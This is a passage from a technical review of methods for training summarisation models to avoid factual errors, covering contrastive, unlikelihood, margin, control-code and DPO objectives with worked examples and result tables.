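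Take one term of the sum, in which the two true summaries have a similarity of 0.9 and five false ones each have a similarity of 0.8 to $y_i$. At a temperature of 1.0, the loss is

$$-\log \frac{e^{0.9}}{e^{0.9} + 5e^{0.8}} = -\log \frac{2.46}{2.46 + 11.13} \approx 1.71$$

If training reduces the five similarities to 0, each false summary contributes $e^0 = 1$ to the denominator, and the loss falls to $-\log(2.46/7.46)$, or about 1.11. At a temperature of 0.1, the program divides every similarity by 0.1 before taking the exponential, so the same change has a much larger effect.

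| Temperature | Loss with false summaries at 0.8 | Loss with false summaries at 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.71 | 1.11 |
| 0.1 | 1.04 | 0.0006 |

If all six similarities were equal, the loss would be 1.79 at either temperature, so 1.71 is barely better than no separation. At a temperature of 1.0, the loss can't fall below 0.52, its value when the true summaries are at 1 and all the false ones are at −1.

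Training pushes a false summary away with a force equal to that summary's share of the denominator divided by the temperature. At CLIFF's temperature of 1.0, the force is 0.16 when the false summaries have a similarity of 0.8, and still 0.13 when their similarity is 0. At a temperature of 0.1, it drops from 1.30 to about 0.001 over the same range. Training at a low temperature therefore pushes hard until the summaries are apart and then nearly stops, while training at CLIFF's temperature pushes gently throughout.

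Temperature also determines how the push is divided among false summaries. Training pushes a false summary with a similarity of 0.8 harder than one with a similarity of 0.3, by a factor of 1.6 at a temperature of 1.0 and 148 at 0.1. A low temperature thus concentrates the push on hard negatives, but it would also concentrate it on mislabelled negatives, which are probably close to the reference too. CLIFF's higher temperature may be one reason it worked despite SysLowCon's many wrong labels.

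### Why separating representations might change the words

Cao and Wang write that comparing true and false summaries raises the probability of the true ones and lowers that of the false ones. This effect does not follow from the formula, because the contrastive loss contains no word probabilities. The effect depends on whether training separates the representations of true and false summaries, whether that separation reaches the states used to generate words, and whether the changed states make false words less likely.

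A related loss in *CO2Sum* gives some evidence of separation. It trains BART's encoder, which processes the input text, to represent an article as similar to its reference summary and dissimilar to a false one. The researchers then replaced a growing share of the words in some summaries with words from the article. This gave the summaries more words in common with the article, but the trained encoder represented them as less similar to it. The same program made the errors for both training and this test, so the result doesn't show that the encoder would detect a summariser's own mistakes.

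The separation is less certain to extend to the states from which CLIFF's summariser generates text. The loss compares the outputs of the extra network, which is not used to generate summaries. Training can lower the loss by adjusting the summariser, the extra network or both, but only changes to the summariser can affect its summaries.

An entity swap also leaves the most important decoder state unchanged. BART's decoder works from left to right, so each state depends only on the article and the words so far. In the short-eared owl example, the reference and the swapped version are identical up to "found emaciated in". The model therefore chooses between "Flintshire" and "Bettisfield" from the same state in both, apart from random noise added during training, and the loss cannot separate the two summaries at that point. Only the states after the name differ, so the loss directly trains the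 model to recognise an error that is already in the text, which is a different task from avoiding the error.

The contrastive loss can affect the choice of name only indirectly. To recognise "Bettisfield" as wrong, the model must compare it with what the article says about the owl, and the weights that make this comparison also help to choose each word. Cross-entropy training, which continues at the same time, can then use the improved comparison. This is plausible, but the contrastive loss doesn't guarantee it. *A Contrastive Framework for Neural Text Generation* (2022), which applies contrastive training to the representations of single tokens, pairs it with a new procedure for choosing words, whereas CLIFF uses ordinary beam search.

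Some of the benefit may have little to do with factual errors. Cao and Wang also trained versions that used the other summaries in the batch, which belong to other articles, as negatives. With PEGASUS on CNN/DailyMail, this raised the QuestEval score from 50.21 to 51.03, nearly as much as entity swaps did (51.16). Entity swaps had a larger advantage on XSum, where they raised the score from 32.50 to 33.09, while unrelated summaries raised it only to 32.64.

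### Which representation works best

Cao and Wang compared representations on XSum, using the decoder's states from the last token only, from named entities only or from all tokens, each with and without the extra network. The table gives BART's QuestEval scores with the network and the change when they removed it. Ordinary cross-entropy training scored 33.09.

| States used | SwapEnt | MaskRel | SysLowCon |
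|---|---|---|---|
| Last token | 33.15 (+0.13) | 33.20 (−0.01) | 33.10 (−0.07) |
| Named entities | 33.35 (−0.13) | 33.34 (−0.14) | 33.32 (−0.29) |
| All tokens | 33.30 (−0.23) | 33.35 (−0.04) | 33.35 (−0.26) |

Averaging the states of only the named entities did about as well as averaging those of all tokens on QuestEval, but using all tokens did better on FactCC with each kind of negative, even SwapEnt, which changes only the entities. The states of later words also carry information about the wrong name, which may be why including them helps.

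Removing the network lowered QuestEval in 14 of the 18 combinations of model, representation and negatives. The changes are fractions of a point, but so are the gains from contrastive training. With swaps as negatives and a representation averaged over all tokens, BART would score 33.07 without the network, no better than with ordinary training.

The models without the network also wrote more nonsensical and repetitive text. A likely reason is that the loss then acts directly on the states from which the model picks its words. The loss can make two true summaries look alike by giving all their states something in common, but if the states at different positions become too similar, the model may repeat words. The loss in *A Contrastive Framework for Neural Text Generation* instead pushes apart the representations of different tokens in the same text.

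If this explanation is right, the extra network protects fluency by weakening the link between a summary's representation and the choice of words. But contrastive training relies on that link to make summaries more accurate.

### Unlikelihood training and the words a swap leaves unchanged

Unlikelihood training lowers the probability of the words in a false summary directly. Huang and colleagues trace it to a 2020 paper that used it against dull and repetitive text. For a false summary $y'$ of $T'$ tokens, the loss is

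$$L_{UL} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T'} \log\left(1 - p(y'_t \mid y'_{<t}, x)\right)$$

where $y'_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $y'_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before it. The loss is small when the model gives every token of the false summary a low probability. Cao and Wang added it to cross-entropy with equal weight, as a comparison for their contrastive loss.

The unlikelihood penalty targets a specific wrong word, while cross-entropy treats all wrong words by the same rule. Suppose that in the summary about Khalil Dale, the reference word is "Pakistan", and the model gives it a probability of 0.6, "Afghanistan" 0.3 and "Quetta" 0.1. The model computes these probabilities from raw scores. Cross-entropy lowers the score of every other word in proportion to its probability, so by 0.3 for "Afghanistan" and 0.1 for "Quetta". Unlikelihood training on a false summary that says "Afghanistan" lowers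 that word's score by another 0.3 and raises the other scores a little. In total, the score for "Afghanistan" falls by 0.6 and the score for "Quetta" by only about 0.06.

*Structural Automata for Neural Semantic Parsing* (2026), which uses unlikelihood training to teach a model a formal grammar, derives these gradients and points out that cross-entropy already lowers the probability of every word except the target. The unlikelihood penalty therefore only reinforces this effect, and it weakens as the wrong word becomes less likely.

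A more serious problem is that unlikelihood training penalises every word in the altered summary, including the correct ones. SwapEnt changes only one of the 16 words in the owl summary. If the model gives each of the 15 unchanged words a probability of 0.9 and "Bettisfield" a probability of 0.1, each unchanged word adds 2.30 to the loss and "Bettisfield" adds 0.11, so nearly all of the penalty falls on correct words.

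Before the name, cross-entropy and unlikelihood training even compete over the same probabilities. The words "found emaciated in" follow the same text in both summaries, so one term raises their probability $p$ while the other lowers it. The combined loss for such a word is

$$-\log p - \log(1-p)$$

which is lowest at $p = 0.5$. A model that minimised it exactly would give each of these words a probability of one half, however clearly the article supported them.

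After the name, the correct and corrupted sentences have different contexts. The penalty there trains the model to treat "is now recuperating well" as unlikely after "Bettisfield". This does not help prevent the wrong name, and it may make the rest of the sentence worse when the model does write one. It may also make the same words less likely in the correct sentence, since the two contexts are so similar.

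The same difficulty arises in training models to reason. *Negative Self-Distillation* (2026) warns that unlikelihood training also penalises ordinary grammatical words, and that its loss grows without limit on tokens the model predicts with high probability, such as punctuation. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) reports that penalising certain tokens in wrong answers makes correct answers less likely, so it reduces the penalty on those tokens.

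In Cao and Wang's experiments, unlikelihood training on swaps sometimes made summaries considerably less factually consistent. With BART on CNN/DailyMail, it cut the FactCC score from 49.07 to 32.37, while contrastive training on the same swaps raised it to 50.96. The words that swapped summaries share with the reference can't fully explain the drop. MaskEnt's false summaries also share most of their words with the reference, but BART scored 48.57 after unlikelihood training on them. PEGASUS lost little even with swaps, falling from 44.44 to 43.02.

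### Penalising only the false span

One remedy is to penalise only the wrong words. Huang and colleagues could do this because GPT-4o had marked the unsupported spans in their models' summaries. Their training set had 111,897 summaries of news articles and messenger conversations, of which 47,678 contained a marked span. They compared three ways of using the spans with a baseline trained only on the summaries without marked spans.

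Two of the methods add a penalty to cross-entropy. The weight $\epsilon$, between 0 and 1, applies to false summaries, and $1-\epsilon$ applies to ordinary cross-entropy on true ones. With $H$ as the set of positions that GPT-4o marked, the penalties for a false summary are

$$L_{\text{ascent}} = \epsilon \sum_{t \in H} \log p(y'_t \mid y'_{<t}, x)$$

$$L_{\text{span}} = -\epsilon \sum_{t \in H} \log\left(1 - p(y'_t \mid y'_{<t}, x)\right)$$

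The first, gradient ascent, is cross-entropy with its sign reversed. The second is unlikelihood training restricted to the marked tokens.

The third method, task vector negation, works on the model's weights. Huang and colleagues fine-tune one copy of the model on true summaries and another on false ones. They then add part of the change that the true summaries caused and subtract part of the change that the false ones caused:

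$$\theta = \theta_0 + (1-\epsilon)(\theta_{\text{true}} - \theta_0) - \epsilon(\theta_{\text{false}} - \theta_0)$$

Here $\theta_0$ stands for the original weights, and $\theta_{\text{true}}$ and $\theta_{\text{false}}$ for those of the two fine-tuned copies. The formula does not treat the marked spans separately, so it also subtracts whatever the copy trained on false summaries learned from their correct parts.

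Gradient ascent worked only with a tiny weight on the false summaries. Huang and colleagues used 0.01, and larger values eventually destroyed the model's ability to write coherent text. Unlikelihood training gave consistent improvements with weights as high as 0.7. The formulas suggest why. Unlikelihood training lowers a wrong token's score in proportion to its probability $p$, so the effect weakens as the token becomes less likely. Gradient ascent lowers the score in proportion to $1-p$. At $p = 0.01$, it lowers the score 99 times as strongly as unlikelihood training with the same weight.

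The table gives consistency ratings out of 5 from G-Eval for the two Llama models. SAMSum is the dataset of conversations. The weights were 0.01 for gradient ascent, 0.5 for unlikelihood training and 0.3 for task vector negation.

| Model | Dataset | True summaries only | Gradient ascent | Unlikelihood | Task vector negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | CNN/DailyMail | 4.139 | 4.171 | 4.306 | 4.084 |
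| Llama 3.2 1B | XSum | 3.875 | 3.838 | 4.100 | 3.741 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | SAMSum | 4.035 | 4.094 | 4.166 | 4.010 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | CNN/DailyMail | 4.733 | 4.737 | 4.796 | 4.785 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | XSum | 4.585 | 4.632 | 4.702 | 4.686 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | SAMSum | 4.581 | 4.641 | 4.749 | 4.760 |

Unlikelihood training beat the baseline for all four models on all three datasets and had the highest rating in 10 of the 12 model-dataset pairs. Huang and colleagues write that every method improved every model, but task vector negation made the smallest model worse on all three datasets. It did better with larger models, and gave Llama 3.1 8B the best AlignScore on every dataset.

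In one conversation, Robert agrees to collect some balloons for Pam and asks Pam to text the shop's address. The baseline's summary said that Robert would help by providing the address. After gradient ascent or unlikelihood training, the summary correctly said that Robert had asked for it. After task vector negation, the summary wrongly said that Pam had asked for help with the shopping, cooking and cleaning.

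GPT-4o both marked the errors for training and gave the G-Eval ratings, so the models may partly have learned to avoid text that GPT-4o rates poorly. This probably doesn't explain the whole gain, because unlikelihood training also improved AlignScore, which doesn't depend on GPT-4o, in all 12 cases. A bigger limitation is that Huang and colleagues did not try penalising every word of the same false summaries. Their results show that span-level penalties help, but without that comparison we can't tell how much of the benefit comes from not penalising the correct words.

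A span can also contain correct or ordinary words. In the examples that Huang and colleagues gave GPT-4o, one marked span is "the entire wreckage will be recovered within a day". Only "entire" and "within a day" may be wrong, but the penalty also falls on "the" and "will be". *Pivot-SD* (2026) narrows the penalty further for reasoning problems, applying it only to selected tokens to leave the valid steps of a failed solution untouched.

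### A margin between true and false summaries

Another objective compares the probability of a whole true summary with that of a false one. Zhu and colleagues score a summary $y$ of $m$ tokens by its average log-probability:

$$S(y) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=1}^{m} \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

They divide by $m$ so that a summary's length doesn't decide its score. The loss is then

$$L_{\text{margin}} = \max\left\{0,\; \gamma + \max_{y' \in N} S(y') - \min_{y \in P} S(y)\right\}$$

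where $P$ is the set of true summaries, $N$ is the set of false ones and $\gamma$ is the required margin. The loss reaches zero once even the least probable true summary scores higher than the most probable false one by at least $\gamma$. Training then stops pushing, which avoids the runaway effect of gradient ascent. Preference optimisation also trains on a difference between log-probabilities, with a different formula.

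With an entity swap, the words before the changed name contribute equally to both totals. If the two versions have the same length, these contributions cancel, which removes the conflict that gave an optimum of 0.5 under unlikelihood training. The contributions of the words after the name don't cancel, because those words follow different text. The loss makes them more likely after the correct name and less likely after the wrong one, which again does little to prevent the error.

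Averaging also reduces the effect of the name on the score. If the model gives "Flintshire" a probability of 0.6 and "Bettisfield" 0.1, their log-probabilities differ by 1.79. Averaged over 16 tokens, this changes the score by only 0.11.

*CO2Sum* deals with both problems by comparing only the replaced words. If $R$ is the set of replaced positions and $\eta$ is the margin, the loss is

$$L_R = \max\left\{0,\; \eta + \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{t \in R}\left[\log p(y'_t \mid y'_{<t}, x) - \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)\right]\right\}$$

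At the first replaced word, where the preceding text is the same in both versions, this loss raises the correct word's raw score and lowers only the wrong word's. *A Simple Contrastive Learning Objective for Alleviating Neural Text Degeneration* (2022) describes the same property in a similar loss for reducing repetition. Cross-entropy instead lowers the scores of all words except the target, including irrelevant ones.

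*CO2Sum* tested this restriction directly. On CNN/DailyMail, ordinary BART scored 70.15 on QAGS, which checks whether questions about a summary have the same answers in the article. Adding a margin over all words raised the score to 71.57, and restricting the margin to the replaced words raised it to 73.22. The restricted version also did best on the paper's other three measures of consistency. According to the paper, a margin over all words is unstable because most words are the same in both summaries. This is better evidence for targeting the incorrect words than Huang and colleagues' study, because the two versions of the loss differ only in where they apply. However, the restricted margin lowered ROUGE-L by about one point on CNN/DailyMail and three on XSum.

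Their example of the effect is less convincing. An article reported that the politician Marco Rubio was seeking the Republican presidential nomination. Ordinary BART wrote that he was "running for president", which the researchers count as inconsistent. Their model mentioned the nomination. Training had made "Republican" more likely and "president" less likely at that point. But most readers would accept both descriptions, so training seems to have favoured a more exact phrase over a looser one that was also true.

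Zhu and colleagues compared their margin with CLIFF's contrastive loss, using the same GPT-3.5 summaries for both. They also trained a version on the true summaries alone. The table gives G-Eval ratings for BART, PEGASUS and Google's Flan-T5 on SAMSum and on DialogSum, another set of conversations.

| Dataset | Model | True summaries only | With margin | With contrastive loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
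| SAMSum | BART | 4.41 | 4.73 | 4.69 |
| SAMSum | PEGASUS | 4.52 | 4.08 | 4.47 |
| SAMSum | Flan-T5 | 4.51 | 4.69 | 4.74 |
| DialogSum | BART | 4.81 | 4.72 | 4.80 |
| DialogSum | PEGASUS | 4.73 | 4.31 | 4.62 |
| DialogSum | Flan-T5 | 4.80 | 4.76 | 4.86 |

The margin lowered the rating in four of the six cases, and PEGASUS's rating fell by about 0.4 points on both datasets. The contrastive loss was safer, since it lowered the rating in only three cases, each time slightly, and never did worse on AlignScore than training on true summaries alone. On DialogSum, the false summaries added little in any form. BART's rating there had already risen from 4.22 with the human-written references to 4.81 when GPT-3.5's true summaries were added.

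### Control codes

A summariser can also learn from false summaries without any penalty. Researchers add a control code to the input, an instruction or marker that tells the model whether to write a true or a false summary, and use ordinary cross-entropy for both. Rajagopal and colleagues did this with the words "generate a wrong summary". Wang and colleagues put one marker before the article for true summaries and another for false ones. Their loss is

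$$L = L_{\text{true}} + \lambda L_{\text{false}}$$

where both terms are cross-entropy losses and $\lambda$ makes the false summaries count half as much as the true ones. After training, they always use the marker for true summaries.

Control codes avoid the problem of shared words, because training raises the probability of "found emaciated in" under both codes. Unlike CLIFF's loss, they also act at the point where the model chooses the name. Given the same article and the same words so far, one code should lead to "Flintshire" and the other to "Bettisfield", so the model has to learn what distinguishes them. A mislabelled negative also does less direct harm, because it teaches the model to write a true summary under the code for false ones, which isn't used when generating summaries.

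The weakness is that no loss term lowers the probability of a false summary under the true code beyond what cross-entropy already does. The method relies on the model learning a general difference between true and false summaries.

On XSum, Wang and colleagues switched the code to test whether it had any effect. ROUGE-1 fell from 45.26 to 37.29 and ROUGE-2 from 22.19 to 15.82. They conclude that the model had learned to distinguish faithful summaries from unfaithful ones. The drop shows that the code changes the output, but ROUGE measures only overlap with the reference. Their false summaries came from invented articles and could differ from the true ones in emphasis as well as in fact, so switching the code would also lower the scores of a model that had learned only the difference in emphasis.

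Rajagopal and colleagues report a result that raises a similar doubt about how the method works. Their summaries with more general nouns had their own instruction and contained no deliberate errors. Training on them still raised the share of sentences that followed from the article, by about three points on CNN/DailyMail and one point on XSum. Type-matched swaps did slightly worse than this on CNN/DailyMail and better on XSum. At least on CNN/DailyMail, much of the benefit may therefore come from practice with varied summaries and instructions rather than from learning what is false.

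Wang and colleagues also trained their method on CLIFF's false summaries and CLIFF on theirs. Their QuestEval scores are higher than Cao and Wang's, so the scores can be compared only within this experiment. On XSum, ordinary training scored 45.22. With SysLowCon's false summaries, the contrastive loss scored 45.48 and control codes 45.23. With false summaries from invented articles, the contrastive loss scored 45.33 and control codes 45.54. On Gigaword and WikiHow, control codes scored higher with both sets of false summaries, but by no more than 0.21 points.

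## Preference optimisation on true and false pairs

Preference optimisation trains a model to favour the better of two outputs for the same input. Developers of large language models commonly use it to make chatbots safer and more helpful, with pairs of outputs that people or other models have ranked. For factual consistency, researchers can make pairs without ranking anything, by labelling an article's reference summary as preferred and a corrupted copy as rejected. In the short-eared owl example, the preferred summary has the owl "found emaciated in Flintshire", and the rejected one has it found in Bettisfield.

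### The loss

Most of these studies use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. For one pair, the loss is

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{p_0(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{p_0(y^- \mid x)}\right)$$

Here $x$ is the article with its instruction, $y^+$ is the preferred summary and $y^-$ is the rejected one. The model in training assigns a summary the probability $p_\theta$, the product of its token probabilities. A frozen copy of the model, saved before training, assigns it the probability $p_0$. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any real number to a value between 0 and 1. The positive number $\beta$ controls how soon the gradient shrinks as the model's preference for $y^+$ over $y^-$ grows relative to the frozen copy's, and a larger value keeps the model closer to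 the frozen copy.

At the start, the two models are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. If $\beta$ is 0.5 and training makes the true summary twice as likely and the false one half as likely, the loss falls to 0.41. It would fall to the same value if the true summary became half as likely and the false one an eighth as likely, because the loss depends only on the ratio between the two changes.

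DPO compares the probabilities of the words in the true and false summaries, whereas a contrastive loss like CLIFF's compares averaged internal representations. DPO therefore acts directly on the choice between "Flintshire" and "Bettisfield". It also needs only one true summary per article. Both summaries share the words before the swapped name, so the probabilities of those words cancel out, as they do with a margin between true and false summaries.

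Duong and colleagues used DPO in SCOPE, with the reference as the preferred text and their noisy, model-written text as the rejected one. They note that contrastive losses on representations had helped models of about 500 million parameters but did not seem to help the larger models they tested. SCOPE improved automatic faithfulness scores by up to 14% over existing methods across summarisation and table description.

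### The case for minimal edits

A model can learn any consistent difference between preferred and rejected texts, including ones unrelated to facts. If the rejected summaries are longer, for example, it may learn to write less. An entity swap leaves the length and wording almost unchanged, so the model has little to learn from except the factual error. *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (2026) applies the same reasoning to a task in which models extract matching or conflicting statements from two texts. Most of its corrupted answers replace an item instead of adding or removing one, so that a model can't use length to tell which answer is corrupted.

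Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026), in *Style-Debiased DPO*, measured how often pairs fail without this control, though they were updating a model's knowledge rather than training it to summarise. The preferred texts were correct answers to questions, and the rejected texts were the model's own answers. A judge model found that about two thirds of the rejected answers in one dataset, and 85.2% in another, were factually correct, so those pairs differed only in style, such as length and phrasing.

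Training on the style-only pairs did harm. In the second dataset, whose questions are about facts that change over time, ordinary DPO reduced overall accuracy from 0.885 to 0.738. Yamamoto and Kawahara then reversed the preference in the style-only pairs and weighted them so that the training data favoured neither style overall. If a third of the pairs contain a real error, each reversed pair counts half as much as the others. With this change, accuracy rose to 0.982.

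This supports entity swaps only indirectly, because none of these pairs came from editing a correct answer. It also shows why mislabelled negatives are a problem. If a swap leaves the summary true, DPO trains the model to prefer one wording over another when both are true.

D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) provide more direct evidence in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*. They had GPT-4 Turbo make small improvements to answers by Llama 3 8B, then used the revisions as preferred texts and the originals as rejected ones. Training on these pairs gave better results on a general benchmark than training on pairs in which a judge chose between two separate answers. It also gave better results than training on pairs in which GPT-4 Turbo wrote a fresh answer, so GPT-4 Turbo's greater ability doesn't explain the gain. But the two texts in a revised pair shared only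 43% of their distinct tokens on average, so they differed by far more than a one-word swap.

*DCRM* (2025) proposes a measure of pair quality based on the same idea. It favours pairs in which the wanted difference is a large part of the total difference. Just asking a language model for a slightly worse text doesn't achieve this. In *A Modular Approach for Clinical SLMs Driven by Synthetic Data* (2025), GPT-4o wrote "marginally wrong" versions of about 131,000 outputs on medical tasks, but the 12 kinds of fault it could introduce included verbosity, poor style and spelling mistakes.

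In summarisation, the smallest edits have not always worked best. Lakara and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 0.5B and had GPT-4o judge what share of the statements in its summaries the source supported. The share was 0.73 without injected errors, 0.71 with entity swaps alone, and 0.77 when they also rewrote one sentence of each rejected summary. The differences are small, but swaps alone showed no sign of helping.

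The benefit also shrank as models grew. With the better mixture of errors, DPO beat ordinary training on references by 0.04 for the smallest model and 0.02 for one with 1.5 billion parameters, and matched it at three and seven billion. Those larger models already scored 0.93 and 0.96, which left little to gain. Training never lowered fluency, as rated by GPT-4o, by more than 0.01 points out of 5.

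### When the preferred summary also becomes less likely

The DPO loss depends only on a ratio, so it can fall even as the true summary becomes less probable. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. Pal and colleagues (2024) had linked it to pairs that differ by only a few edits, which would make entity swaps particularly risky training data.

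The cause is how a model chooses each word. The model turns the article and the summary so far into a vector (a list of numbers) called the state, and it has another vector for every word in its vocabulary. The better a word's vector matches the state, the higher that word's score. To favour "Flintshire" over "Bettisfield", DPO moves the state in the direction given by subtracting the vector for "Bettisfield" from the vector for "Flintshire". The subtraction cancels anything the two names have in common.

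In this invented example, a vector has only two numbers, one for being in Wales and one for being a county. Flintshire and Bettisfield are both in Wales, so training moves the state only towards "county". Suppose it moves by one unit.

| Word | Vector (Wales, county) | Probability before | Change in score | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flintshire | (1, 0.5) | 0.60 | +0.5 | 0.30 |
| Bettisfield | (1, 0) | 0.10 | 0 | 0.03 |
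| Cheshire | (0, 2) | 0.30 | +2 | 0.67 |

"Flintshire" is now ten times as likely as "Bettisfield", up from six times, so the loss has fallen. But the model will probably write "Cheshire", an English county that appears in neither summary. Real training also adjusts the word vectors, which favours "Flintshire", so the result depends on which effect is stronger.

Razin and colleagues produced this failure with one-word answers by training models on a single prompt that asked whether they agreed with a statement. When they trained the small model OLMo 1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell, in the worst case, from 0.85 to 0.01, averaged over ten prompts, and "Yes" was among the words whose probability rose most. The probability of the preferred word fell by at least 0.21 in all their runs.

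The logarithms in the loss add to the problem. Raising the probability of "Flintshire" from 0.6 to 1 increases its logarithm by only 0.51, while lowering "Bettisfield" from 0.1 to 0.01 reduces its logarithm by 2.30, and that logarithm can keep falling without limit. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) argues that the rejected text can therefore dominate training. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reports that in a model with 410 million parameters, the probabilities of the preferred and rejected texts could both fall while the gap between them widened.

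*Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) analyses an extreme case, using a simplified model that ignores word order. In this model, DPO shifts probability towards texts containing only the words that most distinguish the preferred text from the rejected one. For the owl pair, such a text would be "Flintshire" repeated 16 times.

In longer texts, the words after the swap add to the risk, as in unlikelihood training, because the model's states after the two names are similar. Razin and colleagues measure this risk with a similarity score:

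$$\text{CHES} = \langle H^+, H^- \rangle - \lVert H^+ \rVert^2$$

$H^+$ is the sum of the model's states over all positions in the preferred text, $H^-$ is the same sum for the rejected text, and the angle brackets denote their inner product. A higher score means a greater risk. If the two sums have equal norms, the score reaches its maximum of zero when they are identical, so an entity swap should come close to this maximum.

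Razin and colleagues tested the score on two sets of general chatbot data. Preferred texts lost more probability in groups of pairs with higher scores. The number of edits between the two texts did not predict the loss, contrary to what Pal and colleagues had suggested. This weakens the case against minimal edits but doesn't refute it, because ordinary chatbot data probably contains few pairs that differ by a single name.

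### Protecting the preferred summary

Pal and colleagues' remedy, DPO-Positive, adds a penalty whenever the preferred text becomes less likely than it was before training. *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025), on a Polish language model, notes that this variant outperforms ordinary DPO, particularly when the two texts differ by few edits. Other researchers add a cross-entropy term that keeps raising the preferred text's probability.

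Another option is to remove pairs whose responses are too similar. Razin and colleagues trained chatbots to refuse unsafe requests, using data in which both responses were refusals for over 70% of the requests. DPO cut the refusal rate of Llama 3 8B from 74.4% to 33.4%. Adding a cross-entropy term prevented the drop, but keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted similarity scores led to a higher refusal rate. This filter would be of little use on a dataset of entity swaps, because the two summaries in nearly every pair are close copies of each other.

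D'Oosterlinck and colleagues changed the loss so that it controls each probability separately. With $r(y) = \beta \log \left(p_\theta(y \mid x)/p_0(y \mid x)\right)$, one version is

$$L = -\sigma(r(y^+)) + \sigma(r(y^-))$$

This loss decreases as the preferred text becomes more probable and the rejected text less probable, so the two cases in the earlier example no longer get the same loss. A second version is designed to lower both probabilities, for models that already write better than the preferred texts. That could apply to a capable language model trained on XSum, because XSum's reference summaries often contain unsupported details.

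In *SYNFAC-EDIT*, Mishra, Yao and colleagues (2024) trained models to write discharge instructions from hospital notes, and tested a loss called SALT that targets the edited words. SALT aligns the preferred and rejected summaries, raises the probability of words they share and words only in the preferred one, and lowers the probability of words only in the rejected one. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 made the rejected summaries by adding material to the references or removing material from them.

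The table gives GPT-4's ratings for factuality. The last two columns show how often medical students preferred each method to training on the references alone when comparing 50 summaries for factual accuracy.

| Model | Editor | References only | DPO | SALT | DPO preferred | SALT preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | GPT-3.5 | 3.96 | 4.24 | 4.04 | 62% | 44% |
| GPT-2 | GPT-4 | 3.96 | 4.42 | 4.60 | 78% | 72% |
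| Llama 2 7B | GPT-3.5 | 6.48 | 6.61 | 6.54 | 60% | 56% |
| Llama 2 7B | GPT-4 | 6.48 | 6.71 | 6.82 | 60% | 74% |

GPT-4 changed the summaries less than GPT-3.5 did, with ROUGE-1 scores against the originals of 0.86 and 0.55 respectively. SALT was rated higher than DPO with GPT-4's edits, and DPO was rated higher than SALT with GPT-3.5's. This fits the idea that training on close copies requires a loss aimed at the changed words. But DPO also did better with GPT-4's edits than with GPT-3.5's, so close copies didn't make it fail.

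The results only partly concern factual consistency. Three annotators examined a sample of ten and judged that most of GPT-4's omissions produced "hallucinations", but only about a third of its additions did. Leaving out a medication can be dangerous, but the remaining summary may still agree with the notes.

### Ranking the model's own summaries

Researchers can also pair two summaries by the same model and use automatic measures to choose the better one. Both summaries are then in the model's own style, and any errors are ones it makes itself. The method also avoids reference summaries and their unsupported details. However, it relies on automatic measures to detect errors, whereas researchers have some reason to label a summary false when a program has corrupted it. The preferred summary may also contain errors.

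*Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, by Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson, tests whether several weak measures can make up for each other's mistakes. Its data came from XSum and TL;DR, a set of Reddit posts with short summaries. For each text, a model wrote two similar summaries. One was the top beam search result, and the other was either the second-best result or the output of greedy decoding, which takes the most likely token at every step.

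The researchers then scored both summaries with two measures. SBERTScore compares the meaning of summary and source sentences through their embeddings, and SummaC-Conv estimates whether the source sentences support the summary. The researchers kept a pair only if the same summary scored higher on both measures, which removed between 27% and 37% of the pairs. They then trained the model on the rest with DPO.

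They tested four models. BART and GPT-J, an older six-billion-parameter model, had first been trained on reference summaries, while Llama 3.2 3B and a seven-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 had not. The table gives AlignScores out of 100, with ROUGE-L for comparison. An earlier method, model-based preference optimisation, always labels the beam-search summary as preferred, without scoring either summary in the pair. Each method's AlignScore comes from whichever type of pair worked better.

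| Dataset | Model | Before | Beam search always preferred | Measures agree | ROUGE-L, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSum | BART | 61.9 | 62.0 | 86.6 | 36.4, 33.9 |
| XSum | GPT-J | 59.7 | 53.5 | 75.8 | 25.0, 22.3 |
| XSum | Llama | 86.1 | 79.8 | 88.7 | 19.2, 18.3 |
| XSum | DeepSeek | 82.5 | 81.3 | 83.2 | 14.8, 14.0 |
| TL;DR | BART | 84.9 | 88.1 | 94.2 | 25.8, 22.4 |
| TL;DR | GPT-J | 89.6 | 92.3 | 93.8 | 26.8, 22.3 |
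| TL;DR | Llama | 91.4 | 86.4 | 93.5 | 15.6, 15.1 |
| TL;DR | DeepSeek | 89.1 | 89.7 | 90.9 | 15.8, 15.1 |

AlignScore and FactCC rose in every case. The gains were large for BART and GPT-J on XSum and small for the newer models. Ye and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek gained least because it reasons in writing before it summarises, and the measures score only the final summary. They could test training on human preferences only on TL;DR, where it lowered AlignScore for all three models they tried.

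Some of the improvement came from leaving out detail. GPT-4o mini compared 500 summaries from each dataset for overall quality and preferred the original model's in seven of the eight cases, most often citing their greater detail. The test is also not fully independent of the training signal, because AlignScore and SummaC-Conv both estimate whether the source supports the summary.

Ye and colleagues then repeated the training with one measure at a time, and 13 of the 32 single-measure runs lowered the model's AlignScore. For example, using SummaC-Conv alone reduced GPT-J's score on XSum from 59.7 to 54.1 when the training pairs were the top two beam-search results. Using labels from both measures raised the score in all 16 combinations of model, dataset and pair type, even when pairs on which the measures disagreed stayed in the data. Removing those pairs raised the score further in 11 of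 the 16, but did not help BART or GPT-J on TL;DR.

The researchers also tested how similar the two summaries should be, using BART on XSum. Its AlignScore before preference training was 61.9.

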